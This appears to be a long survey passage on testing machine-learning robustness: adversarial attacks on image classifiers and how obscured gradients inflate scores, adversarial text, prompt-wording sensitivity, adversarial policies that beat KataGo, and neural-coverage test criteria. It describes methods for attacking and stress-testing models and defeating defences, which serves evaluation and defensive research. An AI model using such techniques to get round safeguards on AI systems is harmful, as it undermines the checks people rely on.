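Robust accuracy is the share of images that a classifier still labels correctly under attack. A score measured with projected gradient descent (PGD) is only an upper limit on the true value, because the search can miss adversarial examples that exist.

Some defences make adversarial examples harder to find without removing them. If a developer coarsely rounds every pixel value before passing it to the network, a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect on the output. The gradient is then zero almost everywhere, so PGD has no direction to follow, but a larger change can still fool the network. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed that several published defences appeared strong because they obscured gradients in this way. A tester who knows about the rounding can get around it, for example by replacing it with a smooth function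 when calculating the gradient. An attack designed to get around a particular defence is called adaptive.

Carlini and colleagues published a checklist for robustness tests the following year. As *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises it, testers should use adaptive attacks, try several kinds of attack, and check that each one ran until it stopped improving.

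AutoAttack, introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), is a standard package of four attacks with fixed settings, so testers cannot weaken the test by choosing poor ones. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different loss functions. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, needs no gradients because it tries random changes and keeps those that help. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it. If two attacks each fool a classifier on 40 of 100 images, with 30 images in common, together they fool it on 50.

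However, a fixed package of attacks can't adapt fully to each defence. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests defended classifiers with AutoAttack, also records lower scores when somebody finds a stronger attack. One defence scored 18.50 per cent under AutoAttack but 7.40 per cent after testers restarted two of AutoAttack's component attacks, one of them 30 times. Another fell from 71.28 to 64.20 per cent when testers added adversarial images made using the model its developers had started from.

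Stronger attacks often lower published robustness scores. In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) wrote a program that automatically combines attacks, and ran the resulting combination on 45 leading RobustBench defences without tuning it for any of them. It lowered the best known score for 29 of them. Only a proof, covered in a later section, can show that no adversarial example remains within the perturbation limit.

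### What the leaderboard shows

The best RobustBench models are far more robust than the early ones, but they still fail often:

| Images and limit | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% |
| CIFAR-100, ε = 8/255 | 42.66% | 75.22% |
| ImageNet, ε = 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% |

CIFAR-100 has 100 classes and ImageNet has 1,000. The CIFAR figures come from the RobustBench leaderboards, and the ImageNet figures come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares all 186 RobustBench models with ordinary classifiers. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary classifier on the leaderboard labels 94.78 per cent of unaltered images correctly and none under attack.

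The ImageNet figure may be somewhat too high. The leading model uses a defence called MeanSparse, and an adaptive attack lowered another MeanSparse model's CIFAR-10 score from 75.28 to 73.10 per cent. The rankings are also less current than they appear, since Bunzel found no model on the leaderboard newer than 2024.

Robustness reduces accuracy on ordinary images. Bunzel matched each of the 30 robust ImageNet models with an ordinary classifier of the same architecture and found that the robust models were 8.5 percentage points less accurate on average. The most robust ImageNet model is 12.2 points less accurate than the best ordinary classifier, but that gap also reflects differences in architecture and training data. The matched comparison is less reliable for CIFAR, where about 61 per cent of the matches used a classifier whose architecture was only similar.

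### Noise, blur and weather

Most bad images occur without an attacker. ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich released in 2019, applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet photographs, each at five strengths, including random noise, blur from movement or poor focus, snow, frost, fog and heavy image compression. The tester measures the classifier's error rate under each corruption, without searching for harmful changes or needing access to the weights. This is a natural check because the conditions it tests might occur by chance, whereas PGD and AutoAttack are worst-case checks.

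A good result on worst-case changes guarantees little about natural changes, and vice versa. If a classifier withstands every change of up to 4/255 per pixel, it also withstands random noise within that limit. But fog can change a dark pixel by 100/255, so the worst-case result doesn't directly show whether the classifier withstands fog.

Passing a noise test is even weaker evidence of robustness to worst-case changes. Suppose an image has d pixel values and the loss gradient has the same magnitude g for each. If every value moves by ε in the direction that raises the loss, which is the worst case, the loss rises by about εgd. If each value instead moves up or down by ε at random, most of the effects cancel, and the loss typically shifts by about εg√d. The worst change therefore has √d times the effect, or about 55 times for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values. As a result, a classifier can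 handle faint noise well and still have zero accuracy under AutoAttack.

How closely the two kinds of score correlate depends on the model and the corruption. Bunzel cautions that results on corrupted images or other shifts in the data may differ from AutoAttack results. A developer who needs a sign classifier to work in fog has to test it in fog, and one who fears tampering with its input also needs a worst-case check.

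A high robustness score does not mean that a classifier sorts images as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, took four robust ImageNet classifiers and used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that two of them labelled differently, for example as "lion" and "golden retriever". Sixty people then chose between the two labels. The majority choice of the other participants predicted an individual's answer about 86 per cent of the time, while the classifiers predicted it between 48.6 and 51.3 per cent of the time.

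The average of about 50 per cent across all four classifiers in that second result was built into the experiment, because the two classifiers always disagreed and exactly one of them matched each person's answer. The experiment does show that none of the four matched people's answers clearly more often than the rest. In a fairer comparison, 17 other robust classifiers that Reznik and colleagues had not used to make the pictures agreed with individual participants 67.3 per cent of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3 per cent of the time. The pictures were deliberately difficult, so the gap on ordinary photographs may be smaller.

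### Small changes to text

PGD relies on small steps, which text does not allow. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, and a tester with the weights can use the gradient to calculate how to adjust those numbers to raise the loss. But the adjusted list will almost never correspond to a real token. The tester has to make a larger change to reach one, and the gradient is poor at predicting the effect of that change because it describes the loss only near the starting point.

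Researchers therefore search through replacements, for example by swapping words for synonyms and keeping the swaps that raise the loss. With ten synonyms for each word in a 20-word sentence, there are 200 ways to replace one word and 19,000 ways to replace two. The search can still find errors, but a failed search is weaker evidence of robustness than a failed run of PGD on an image.

Deciding what counts as a small change is even harder. Altering one letter turns "your refund is now available" into "your refund is not available", which means the opposite, while a good paraphrase can replace nearly every word and keep the meaning. A limit on the number of edited letters or words would allow the first change and forbid the second.

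*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris et al., 2020) proposed four requirements for an adversarial sentence, and *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) explains them with examples. The new sentence should keep the original meaning and introduce no grammatical errors, such as a future tense for something happening now. Its characters should stay close to those of the original, and it should not look suspicious, as a word from Shakespeare would in a modern academic paper. These requirements can conflict. The paraphrase above, for example, keeps the meaning but shares few characters with the original.

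Morris and colleagues found that many of the altered sentences in published attacks changed the original meaning or broke the grammar. Part of the problem was that earlier researchers had asked human judges whether two sentences were "similar", and people may say yes because only a few words differ, even if the meaning has changed. Morris and colleagues instead asked judges to rate, from 1 to 5, how strongly they agreed that the change preserved the meaning, and accepted a sentence only if its average rating reached a threshold.

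A later study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), asked participants to label the altered texts and compared their answers with the original labels. It also showed them unaltered texts, which provide a baseline because people mislabel some of those too. If, for example, participants label 90 per cent of the originals correctly but only 70 per cent of the altered versions, the attack has probably made many texts ambiguous or changed their meaning. The study also separated grammatical errors that the attack introduced from those already in the original texts.

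Counting changes that alter a sentence's meaning makes a text classifier look less robust than it is. Suppose an attack changes the label of 80 out of 100 sentences, but judges find that only 30 of the 80 kept their meaning. The attack has exposed 30 errors, and the other 50 new labels may be correct because those sentences now mean something different. Image benchmarks largely avoid this problem by keeping ε small, but a large enough ε would cause it too. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than half its range can turn any photograph into a uniform grey.

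### Sensitivity to the wording of a prompt

For language models, the counterpart of a noise or weather test is to vary the prompt as ordinary users or developers might. The tester can reword the instructions, change the order of the examples, or label multiple-choice options 1 to 4 instead of A to D. The usual concern is that a benchmark score depends partly on such choices.

Average scores can hide the effects of a small change, such as a new prompt format. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly with each of two formats, but only 72 questions correctly with both. The outcome then differs on 16 questions. Some of those differences may come from randomness, so the tester should also repeat each format unchanged.

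Counting only the 72 questions that the model gets right in both formats gives a small-scale version of robust accuracy. It covers a short list of changes instead of every change within ε. Gu and Chen tested logical rewording this way and found that models with almost the same accuracy on the base questions differed widely in how many they got right in all five versions.

These scores depend on which versions the tester includes. Adding a sixth version can lower the score but not raise it, so scores from benchmarks with different lists aren't directly comparable. With images, by contrast, everyone who uses ε = 8/255 is testing the same set of changes, even if their attacks differ in strength.

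Tests that use a fixed collection of attacks also overstate the robustness of the safeguards that developers add to language models.

### Disturbed observations

A tester can attack a driving policy that receives camera images in much the same way as an image classifier, and early research on attacking reinforcement-learning policies mainly altered observations. The tester adds a small change δₜ to the observation oₜ at each step, so the policy chooses its action from oₜ + δₜ. The aim is to find the sequence δ₁, δ₂, …, each within the limit, that gives the lowest total reward over the whole run, whereas an attack on a classifier aims to change one label.

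Small effects can add up over that run. For example, a car might travel at 25 metres per second with a camera that takes 20 images a second. If an altered image makes the policy steer half a degree off course until the next image arrives, the car drifts about 1 centimetre sideways. If this happens in the same direction for 80 consecutive images, the drift reaches 87 centimetres in four seconds. If the direction varies randomly, most of the errors cancel and the typical drift is about 10 centimetres. A good policy would also detect the drift and steer back, whereas a classifier that processes one image at a time cannot correct earlier errors.

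The change that alters the steering angle most may do no harm if it happens on an empty road, while a much smaller error just before a bend can cause a crash. Searching over whole runs is more informative but takes more computation, because the tester has to simulate the consequences of each change.

The altered observations also have to make sense in the setting. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, discuss an attack that made a Go program play badly by adding two stones to the board. They object that an attacker who could force moves on an opponent could win more easily by, for example, making it resign. In their own experiments, the attacker could influence the program only by playing against it.

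### The Go experiments

In the board game Go, two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible future moves. It plays better with more "visits", roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. At 4,096 visits it is much stronger than the best human players.

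The researchers trained an adversary program by having it play repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the weights or gradients. It trained only on its own moves so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules in use. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing in such positions, and this adversary lost its next 1,000 games.

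They trained another adversary against the patched program, using about 14 per cent as much computation as KataGo's own training. The adversary led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. This "cyclic attack" won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

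More search helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 72 per cent of games when KataGo used 10 million visits, which would take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The win rate comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could plausibly lie between about 58 and 84 per cent.

The adversary loses even to human amateurs and wins only by exploiting a specific weakness. Other Go programs share that weakness to some extent, since the same adversary won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo without training against either. People can also learn the strategy. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90 per cent of games without a computer's help.

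KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023 the original adversary lost all 50 games against the new network at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the defended networks, and it used a slightly different cyclic attack to win 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits.

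Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two new ones. For the first new defence, they alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. The second addressed a possible weakness in KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board and might therefore misjudge large rings. They trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

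| KataGo version or defence | Adversary | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2022 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| | | 10 million | 72% |
| Training on cyclic positions, May 2023 | New cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| | | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| Same defence, December 2023 | New cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| | | 65,536 | 27% |
| | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Same defence, May 2024 | New cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
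| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Adversary from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| | Separately trained cyclic | 512 | 81% |
| | | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | New cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27 per cent figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's online summary of its research. In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and the rules then forbid it from recapturing at once. The attack became less effective as KataGo searched more, but it showed that the program had weaknesses besides the one involving rings.

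All three defences worked against existing attacks. After nine rounds, for example, KataGo lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to any earlier adversary at moderate levels of search. But at 512 visits it lost most games to a new adversary whose training had used less than 5 per cent as much computation as KataGo's. As with image classifiers in 2018, testing only with the old attacks would have suggested that the defence had almost solved the problem.

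The defences did make attacks take more computation, particularly at high visit counts. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a much larger and more varied set of attacks might eventually work, but finding the attacks was the bottleneck, taking 18 times as much computation as defending against them. The vision transformer also lost games to attacks, which suggests that convolutional networks are not the underlying cause. The researchers suspect the cause is that KataGo trains against itself, since an opponent with the same weakness would never exploit it.

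Robustness also needs a different definition for a Go program, because no ε limits the adversary's moves. Tseng and colleagues use three criteria. A robust program should not make losing blunders that a human would avoid, training an adversary to beat it should take a lot of computation, and extra search should help it overcome any weaknesses. A win rate is hard to interpret without knowing how much computation each side used. There is no dispute about whether a failure is real, as there often is with text, because every move in these games is legal and the rules decide who won.

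Cooperative tasks need a further restriction, because a partner that refuses to help can ruin any team's score. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) therefore searches for partners that act rationally, meaning they behave in a way that would make sense with some other teammate. In Overcooked, a game in which two players prepare meals together, a policy that earned a reward of 240 with a copy of itself earned only 4.6 with such a partner. Since the method rules out sabotage, the low score suggests that the policy had learned to work with its own habits and could not adapt to another player's.

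## Measuring how much of a model the tests have exercised

The Overcooked policy looked competent when researchers paired it only with a copy of itself. Testers want to know in advance which parts of a system's behaviour their tests have missed. A coverage criterion measures how much of a model, its inputs or its behaviour a set of tests has exercised.

### From lines of code to neurons

Suppose the sales-tax function adds nothing to the price of a book and 20 per cent to the price of any other product. A tester who tries only a lamp never runs the line for books. Line coverage, the share of lines that at least one test runs, would reveal the gap. Tests can't reveal a fault in a line they never run, so low coverage is a clear warning. High coverage is weaker evidence, because a test can run a faulty line and still get the right answer.

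Line coverage is almost useless for a neural network, which runs the same code for every input. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, tested 15 networks and found that ten random inputs were enough to run every line of code. Inputs differ instead in the values they produce inside the network. Each neuron combines numbers from the previous layer into one output and passes it on. Pei and colleagues call a neuron activated if its output exceeds a threshold t, and they define neuron coverage as

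NC(T) = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x ∈ T}| / |N|,

where N is the set of neurons, T is the set of tests and out(n, x) is the output of neuron n for input x. The ten inputs that ran all the code activated between 0.3 and 33.1 per cent of the neurons, at a threshold of 0.75.

Neuron coverage is based on the idea that neurons tend to respond to different features, such as edges or wheels, so tests that activate few neurons have tried few of the rules the network learned. Pei and colleagues give the example of a network that tells cars from faces. It might mistake a clown for a car because a red nose activates a "red" neuron and a "nose" neuron together, which ordinary photographs rarely do. But neuron coverage would miss this case too. If the tests already include a red car and an ordinary face, both neurons count as covered, so adding the clown does not raise coverage.

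The analogy with code has other weaknesses. A line of code either runs or doesn't, but every neuron produces an output for every input, and an output just below the threshold can still affect the result. Testers also usually can't trace a network's error to one place, so there may be no faulty neuron for a test to reach.

### Four neurons and three inputs

Take a sign classifier with four neurons whose outputs ranged from 0 to 1 on the training images. The threshold is 0.5.

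| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Activated | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1, 2 | Correct |
| Speed limit sign | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 2, 3 | Correct |
| Stop sign with a sticker | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1, 2 | Wrong |

The first two inputs activate three of the four neurons, so coverage is 75 per cent. The third input reveals an error but activates only neurons 1 and 2, so coverage stays at 75 per cent. A tester who kept only the inputs that raised coverage would discard the only one that revealed an error.

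Later criteria look at the outputs in more detail. K-multisection coverage divides each neuron's range on the training data into k equal sections and counts how many sections the tests reach:

KMNC(T) = Σₙ |{m : out(n, x) ∈ Sₙₘ for at least one x ∈ T}| / (k × |N|),

where Sₙₘ is section m of the range of neuron n. With k = 4, the first two inputs reach 7 of the 16 sections, or 44 per cent. The stickered sign reaches one more, because neuron 4 outputs 0.4, and coverage rises to 50 per cent. However, a correctly labelled image that produced the same outputs would raise it by the same amount.

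Boundary coverage counts outputs outside the training range. If U is the set of neurons that some test pushes above their highest training output, and L is the set that some test pushes below their lowest, then

NBC(T) = (|U| + |L|) / (2 × |N|).

If the sticker pushed neuron 1 to 1.2, boundary coverage would rise from 0 to 12.5 per cent. A variant called strong neuron activation coverage uses only the upper end, |U| / |N|.

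These criteria treat each neuron separately. In 2023 Yuan, Pang and Wang proposed NLC, which looks at how the neurons in a layer vary together:

NLC(T) = Σ over layers of Σᵢⱼ |cov(nᵢ, nⱼ)|.

The covariance cov(nᵢ, nⱼ) is the average, over the test inputs, of (nᵢ − its mean) × (nⱼ − its mean). When i = j, this is the variance of a single neuron. Tests that produce widely varying outputs therefore score higher. Some versions rescale the total, but a layer has no natural point of full coverage.

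Unlike line coverage, NLC can also fall when a tester adds an input. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and two inputs produce the outputs (0, 0) and (2, 2). Both variances and the covariance are 1, so the four terms add up to 4. A third input that produces (1, 1) lowers the total to 2.67, because it lies at the average of the first two.

Other criteria count the neurons that have been among the k most active in their layer, or check whether one neuron alone can change the sign of another in the next layer. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers on such methods, the earliest from 2017. Researchers use coverage to judge whether a test set is adequate, guide the creation of new inputs, and decide which inputs to label first.

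The scores depend heavily on settings that the tester chooses. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, measured how much of several networks the standard test images covered:

| Network | Threshold 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 (handwritten digits) | 100% | 61.9% | 31.0% | 23.8% |
| ResNet20 (small colour photographs) | 100% | 100% | 99.2% | 14.0% |

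The second network looks far better tested than the first at a threshold of 0.5 but worse at 0.75, even though the networks and images are the same. A coverage figure therefore means little without its threshold, and a target such as "90 per cent coverage" can't carry over from one network to another.

### How DeepXplore searches for failures

DeepXplore, the tool that Pei and colleagues built, combines neuron coverage with differential testing. It needs at least two networks trained for the same task and a set of unlabelled images to start from. It alters an image until one network disagrees with the rest, while also trying to activate new neurons:

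1. Choose an image x to which all the networks give the same label c, and pick one network j at random.
2. Pick a neuron n that no test has activated so far.
3. Calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the quantity

   Σₖ≠ⱼ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁ Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂ fₙ(x),

   where Fₖ(x)[c] is the probability that network k gives to label c, and fₙ(x) is the output of neuron n.
4. Change the image slightly in the direction that raises this quantity, within limits that keep it realistic.
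5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until network j gives a different label from the others, then save the image and record which neurons it activated.

The first two parts of the formula make up the disagreement term, which increases when the other networks stay confident in label c while network j loses confidence. The last part is the coverage term. λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the parts.

Suppose three classifiers give "stop" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, and the tool picks the third as network j. With λ₁ = 1, the disagreement term is 0.9 + 0.8 − 0.9 = 0.8. If darkening the image changes the probabilities to 0.85, 0.8 and 0.3, the term rises to 1.35. If darkening also raises the chosen neuron's output from 0.1 to 0.6, and λ₂ = 0.1, the coverage term rises by only 0.05.

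DeepXplore's limits permitted much more visible changes than most adversarial attacks make. It could brighten or darken the whole image, cover part of it with a rectangle, or add small black patches like dirt on a lens. To keep Android apps working, it could add entries to the file that lists an app's permissions and components but couldn't remove any.

DeepXplore found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements for each of the 15 networks, starting from 2,000 inputs per run. One driving network correctly steered left on a road image but steered right, towards the guardrail, on a slightly darker version. These disagreements are useful to find, but they don't show that coverage helped, because the disagreement term in DeepXplore's objective could have produced them alone.

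Pei and colleagues tested this by running DeepXplore on handwritten digits with and without the coverage term:

| Run | Neuron coverage, without and with the term | Disagreements found | Average distance from the starting image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.4% → 70.6% | 871 → 776 | 237.9 → 283.3 |
| 2 | 66.7% → 67.8% | 789 → 680 | 194.6 → 253.2 |
| 3 | 68.9% → 70.2% | 734 → 658 | 170.8 → 182.7 |

The coverage term reduced the number of disagreements by 10 to 14 per cent. Pei and colleagues argue that the remaining ones were more diverse, which matters more than the total because many disagreements can have the same cause. But they measured diversity as the total change in pixel values from the starting image. A hundred images can each differ greatly from their starting images and still expose the same weakness, so the experiment doesn't show whether the coverage term found more kinds of failure.

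There is better evidence that neuron coverage reflects variety in the inputs. In a network with 268 neurons, two images of the same digit shared 74.2 activated neurons on average, compared with 45.9 for two images of different digits.

### Does coverage track faults in image classifiers?

Most early support for the newer criteria came from experiments in which researchers measured the coverage of a set of ordinary images, added an equal number of adversarial examples, and found that coverage rose. They concluded that the criteria were sensitive to errors.

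Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, pointed out that adding an equal number of adversarial examples to a test set also doubles its size. In their experiment, 5,000 ordinary photographs gave 58.5 per cent k-multisection coverage of a ResNet-20 network. Adding 5,000 adversarial examples raised coverage to 63.8 per cent, and adding 5,000 more ordinary photographs instead raised it to 64.5 per cent.

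Chen and colleagues then kept the size of the test sets fixed, built 500 sets at a time from random mixtures of ordinary and adversarial inputs, and checked whether sets with more adversarial inputs had higher coverage. They tested nine combinations of dataset and network, mostly for image classification, with up to four attacks on each, for a total of 29 cases. K-multisection coverage had at least a moderate positive correlation with the share of adversarial inputs in only one case, and a negative correlation in 13. Strong neuron activation coverage did best among the neuron-based criteria, with at least a moderate positive correlation in five cases.

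Adversarial examples are a demanding test of the neuron-based criteria, since they're close copies of ordinary images and may activate much the same neurons. Chen and colleagues therefore also looked at the share of inputs, including ordinary ones, that the model got wrong. They again found that the criteria did not generally have a moderate or strong correlation with this share.

Researchers also tested whether coverage is related to a model's robustness. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2019) compared 100 image classifiers, 75 of them retrained on adversarial examples. Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation, between −0.16 and −0.29, with an estimate of how large a change to the input is needed to fool the classifier.

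This comparison is weaker evidence against coverage than it seems, because Dong and colleagues used the same test images for every classifier trained on a given dataset. Any difference in coverage therefore came from the classifiers, whereas coverage is supposed to measure the tests. Similarly, if several programs were run on the same tests, a programmer wouldn't expect the one with the highest line coverage to have the fewest faults.

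Their other experiment is more relevant because developers often retrain models on the failures they find. Dong and colleagues added adversarial examples to the tests, recorded how much coverage rose, and retrained the classifiers on adversarial examples made the same way. Larger increases in coverage were not associated with larger improvements in robustness.

In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) retrained some classifiers on generated images that raised coverage and others on generated images that didn't, and found no significant difference in quality. Across four datasets and nine models, they also confirmed an earlier finding that a coverage-guided tool uncovered fewer failures than attacks that follow the gradient, such as PGD. They note that Harel-Canada and colleagues had modified PGD to favour higher neuron coverage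 and found that this made it worse at producing adversarial examples.

Supporters of coverage have responded mainly by proposing better criteria, such as NLC. In 2023, Ji, Ma and colleagues introduced another, causality-aware coverage, which treats the network as a graph of causes and effects. It measures how many of the links between neurons a statistical test can recover from the outputs that the test inputs produce. Both criteria use relationships between neurons that simple counts don't capture.

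Supporters have also changed what they expect coverage to measure. Yuan and colleagues tested NLC partly by checking that it gives a varied set of inputs a higher score than a set of near-copies. This is a reasonable goal, because a tester should know if 5,000 test images are all near-copies of one photograph. But a varied test set can still miss the inputs on which a model fails, so a criterion that passes this check may still be a poor guide to whether a test set will find faults.

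### What counts as a neuron in a language model

Applying these criteria to language models requires deciding what counts as a neuron. Most current language models are transformers, which are built from repeated blocks. Each block has an attention part, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) counts the outputs of both parts as neurons, along with one set of intermediate results in each. It leaves out the queries, keys and values, which the attention part uses to compute its output.

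A transformer applies the same weights to every token, so a neuron defined this way produces one output per token. Ren and colleagues average these outputs to get one number per neuron for each text. Testers of image classifiers often similarly average a feature detector's outputs over all positions in the image.

Averaging a neuron's output over all tokens can hide changes that matter in text. Suppose a neuron responds to negation and outputs 0.9 for the word "not" and 0.1 for every other token. Its average over a 20-token sentence is (0.9 + 19 × 0.1) / 20 = 0.14 if the sentence contains one "not", and 0.10 if it contains none. With a threshold of 0.5, the neuron counts as inactive in both cases, even though "not" reverses the meaning. In a 200-token message, the difference shrinks from 0.04 to 0.004. Using the highest output instead of the average would detect the word, but long texts would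 then tend to activate more neurons because they contain more tokens.

### A 2026 study of transformers

Ren and colleagues tested seven criteria on open language models with up to 7 billion parameters, including BERT, T5 and Llama 2. Four of the six tasks involved classification, such as judging the sentiment of a review or deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. The other two were translation and summarisation.

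Their main experiment addressed the problem that Chen and colleagues had found in the early studies. They started with 5,000 texts that the model classified correctly. From these they made 5,000 adversarial versions, in which small edits changed the model's answer, and 5,000 noisy versions, in which similar edits left the answer unchanged. In one example, the model had to judge whether two questions matched. Changing "medicine" to "medicwne" altered its answer, but changing "How" to "Htow" did not. If coverage is sensitive to errors, the adversarial versions should raise it more than the noisy ones.

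Without the noisy versions, the results would have looked impressive. For Llama 2, adversarial texts raised boundary coverage from 45 per cent to between 62 and 68 per cent, depending on the attack. The comparison with noise gives a different picture. These are the increases for models of the same type as Llama 2, in percentage points:

| Criterion | Increase from noisy texts | Increase from adversarial texts |
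|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| K-multisection coverage, k = 100 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Boundary coverage | 21.6 | 22.1 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 21.8 | 22.6 |
| NLC | −1.9 | −1.3 |
| Causality-aware coverage | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Ren and colleagues report that, on average, errors added only 0.32 percentage points more coverage than noise (their results section gives 0.28). This average somewhat understates the difference because it includes cases where coverage was already close to 100 per cent and could hardly rise. The difference was statistically significant in 16 of the 33 combinations of criterion, setting and model type, so the signal is probably real, but it's too small to use. A tester who sees boundary coverage rise by 22 points can't tell whether the new texts contain thousands of errors or none.

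Coverage tracked the variety of the texts much better. Ren and colleagues compared the original 5,000 texts with two sets made from slight variations on a small number of them, one the same size as the original and one larger. They expected coverage to be highest for the original texts, then the larger set of variations, then the smaller one. This order held in 26 of 33 cases for classification and 18 of 22 for translation and summarisation.

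Part of that order is expected because a larger set usually covers more, so it is fairer to compare the two sets of equal size. In the classification results, the varied set scored higher in 30 of 33 cases and tied in the other three, where both sets covered at least 99 per cent.

They also tested whether coverage reflects class balance. They compared 2,500 texts from one class, 5,000 from the same class, and 5,000 split between two classes. Coverage rose in that order in 30 of 33 cases. When a tester already has labels, counting the texts in each class is simpler, but coverage might help spot a narrow set of unlabelled texts.

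NLC was the least reliable criterion for variety, for the reason the two-neuron example showed. A variant called NLC+ ignores any input that would lower the total, but its score depends on the order in which the tester supplies the inputs.

Ren and colleagues used coverage to guide how they created new texts. They made random changes to 1,000 texts, such as replacing words with synonyms, until they had 10,000 new versions. When coverage guided the process, the program kept any version that raised coverage and altered it further.

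| Guidance | Versions that changed the model's answer, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 1,801 |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| All three | 2,045 |

Using all three criteria raised the success rate from 15.89 to 20.45 per cent. The paper's introduction gives the gain as 3.35 per cent, but the detailed results support 4.56 percentage points.

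It's unclear how much of the gain came from coverage. The guided program could make further changes to texts it had already altered, whereas the baseline made random changes to the originals. A text with several changes is more likely to get a different answer, but its meaning is also more likely to have changed. A better baseline would choose altered texts at random to change further, keeping them at the same rate as the guided program. The researchers also fixed the number of texts rather than the computing time. Guidance by all three criteria took about 265 seconds for classification, and they don't report how many failures random changes could have found with the extra time.

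The results were similar for models between 110 million and 7 billion parameters, so size alone doesn't seem to make the criteria fail within that range. The criteria would need more computing resources for much larger models, particularly NLC, which needs a table of 100 million covariances for a layer of 10,000 neurons.

### Reinforcement learning and the problem of reachable states

Neuron coverage is easy to calculate for the policies in reinforcement-learning research, which are often small networks, but it is harder to interpret. Trujillo, Linares-Vásquez and colleagues (2020), in *Does Neuron Coverage Matter for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, studied Mountain Car, a simple task in which a car in a valley has too little power to drive straight up the hill and must roll back and forth to build up speed.

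One study of a reinforcement-learning agent compared neuron coverage with the agent's reward and found that high coverage didn't necessarily go with high reward. Coverage was highest when the agent explored a great deal, which exposed the network to many situations without making it better at the task. The study concluded that neuron coverage alone was little help in judging whether the network was well designed.

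This is a sensible warning against using coverage to measure quality, but it leaves open the main testing question, whether coverage helps testers find failures. Reward measures how well the policy performs, whereas coverage is meant to measure how thoroughly testers have exercised it. Researchers would need to compare equally large sets of episodes for the same policy and check whether those with higher coverage contain more failures.

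Other criteria count the states and actions that appear in the tests. In Mountain Car, the state consists of the car's position and speed, and the three possible actions are push left, push right and do nothing. A tester could divide position and speed into 20 ranges each, giving 400 cells, and measure what share of the cells the test episodes visit. Pairing each cell with each action gives 1,200 combinations.

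Full coverage is usually impossible. Some cells may be physically unreachable, such as those that combine a high speed with a position where the car can't build it up. A trained policy also tends to choose the same action in similar states, so its tests might reach only about a third of the 1,200 combinations. A good policy drives efficiently to the top and avoids many states that a poor policy would visit. A low score can therefore mean that the tests are narrow, that the policy is good, or that the cells are unreachable. The tester can reduce this problem by starting episodes in many states, if the simulator allows it.

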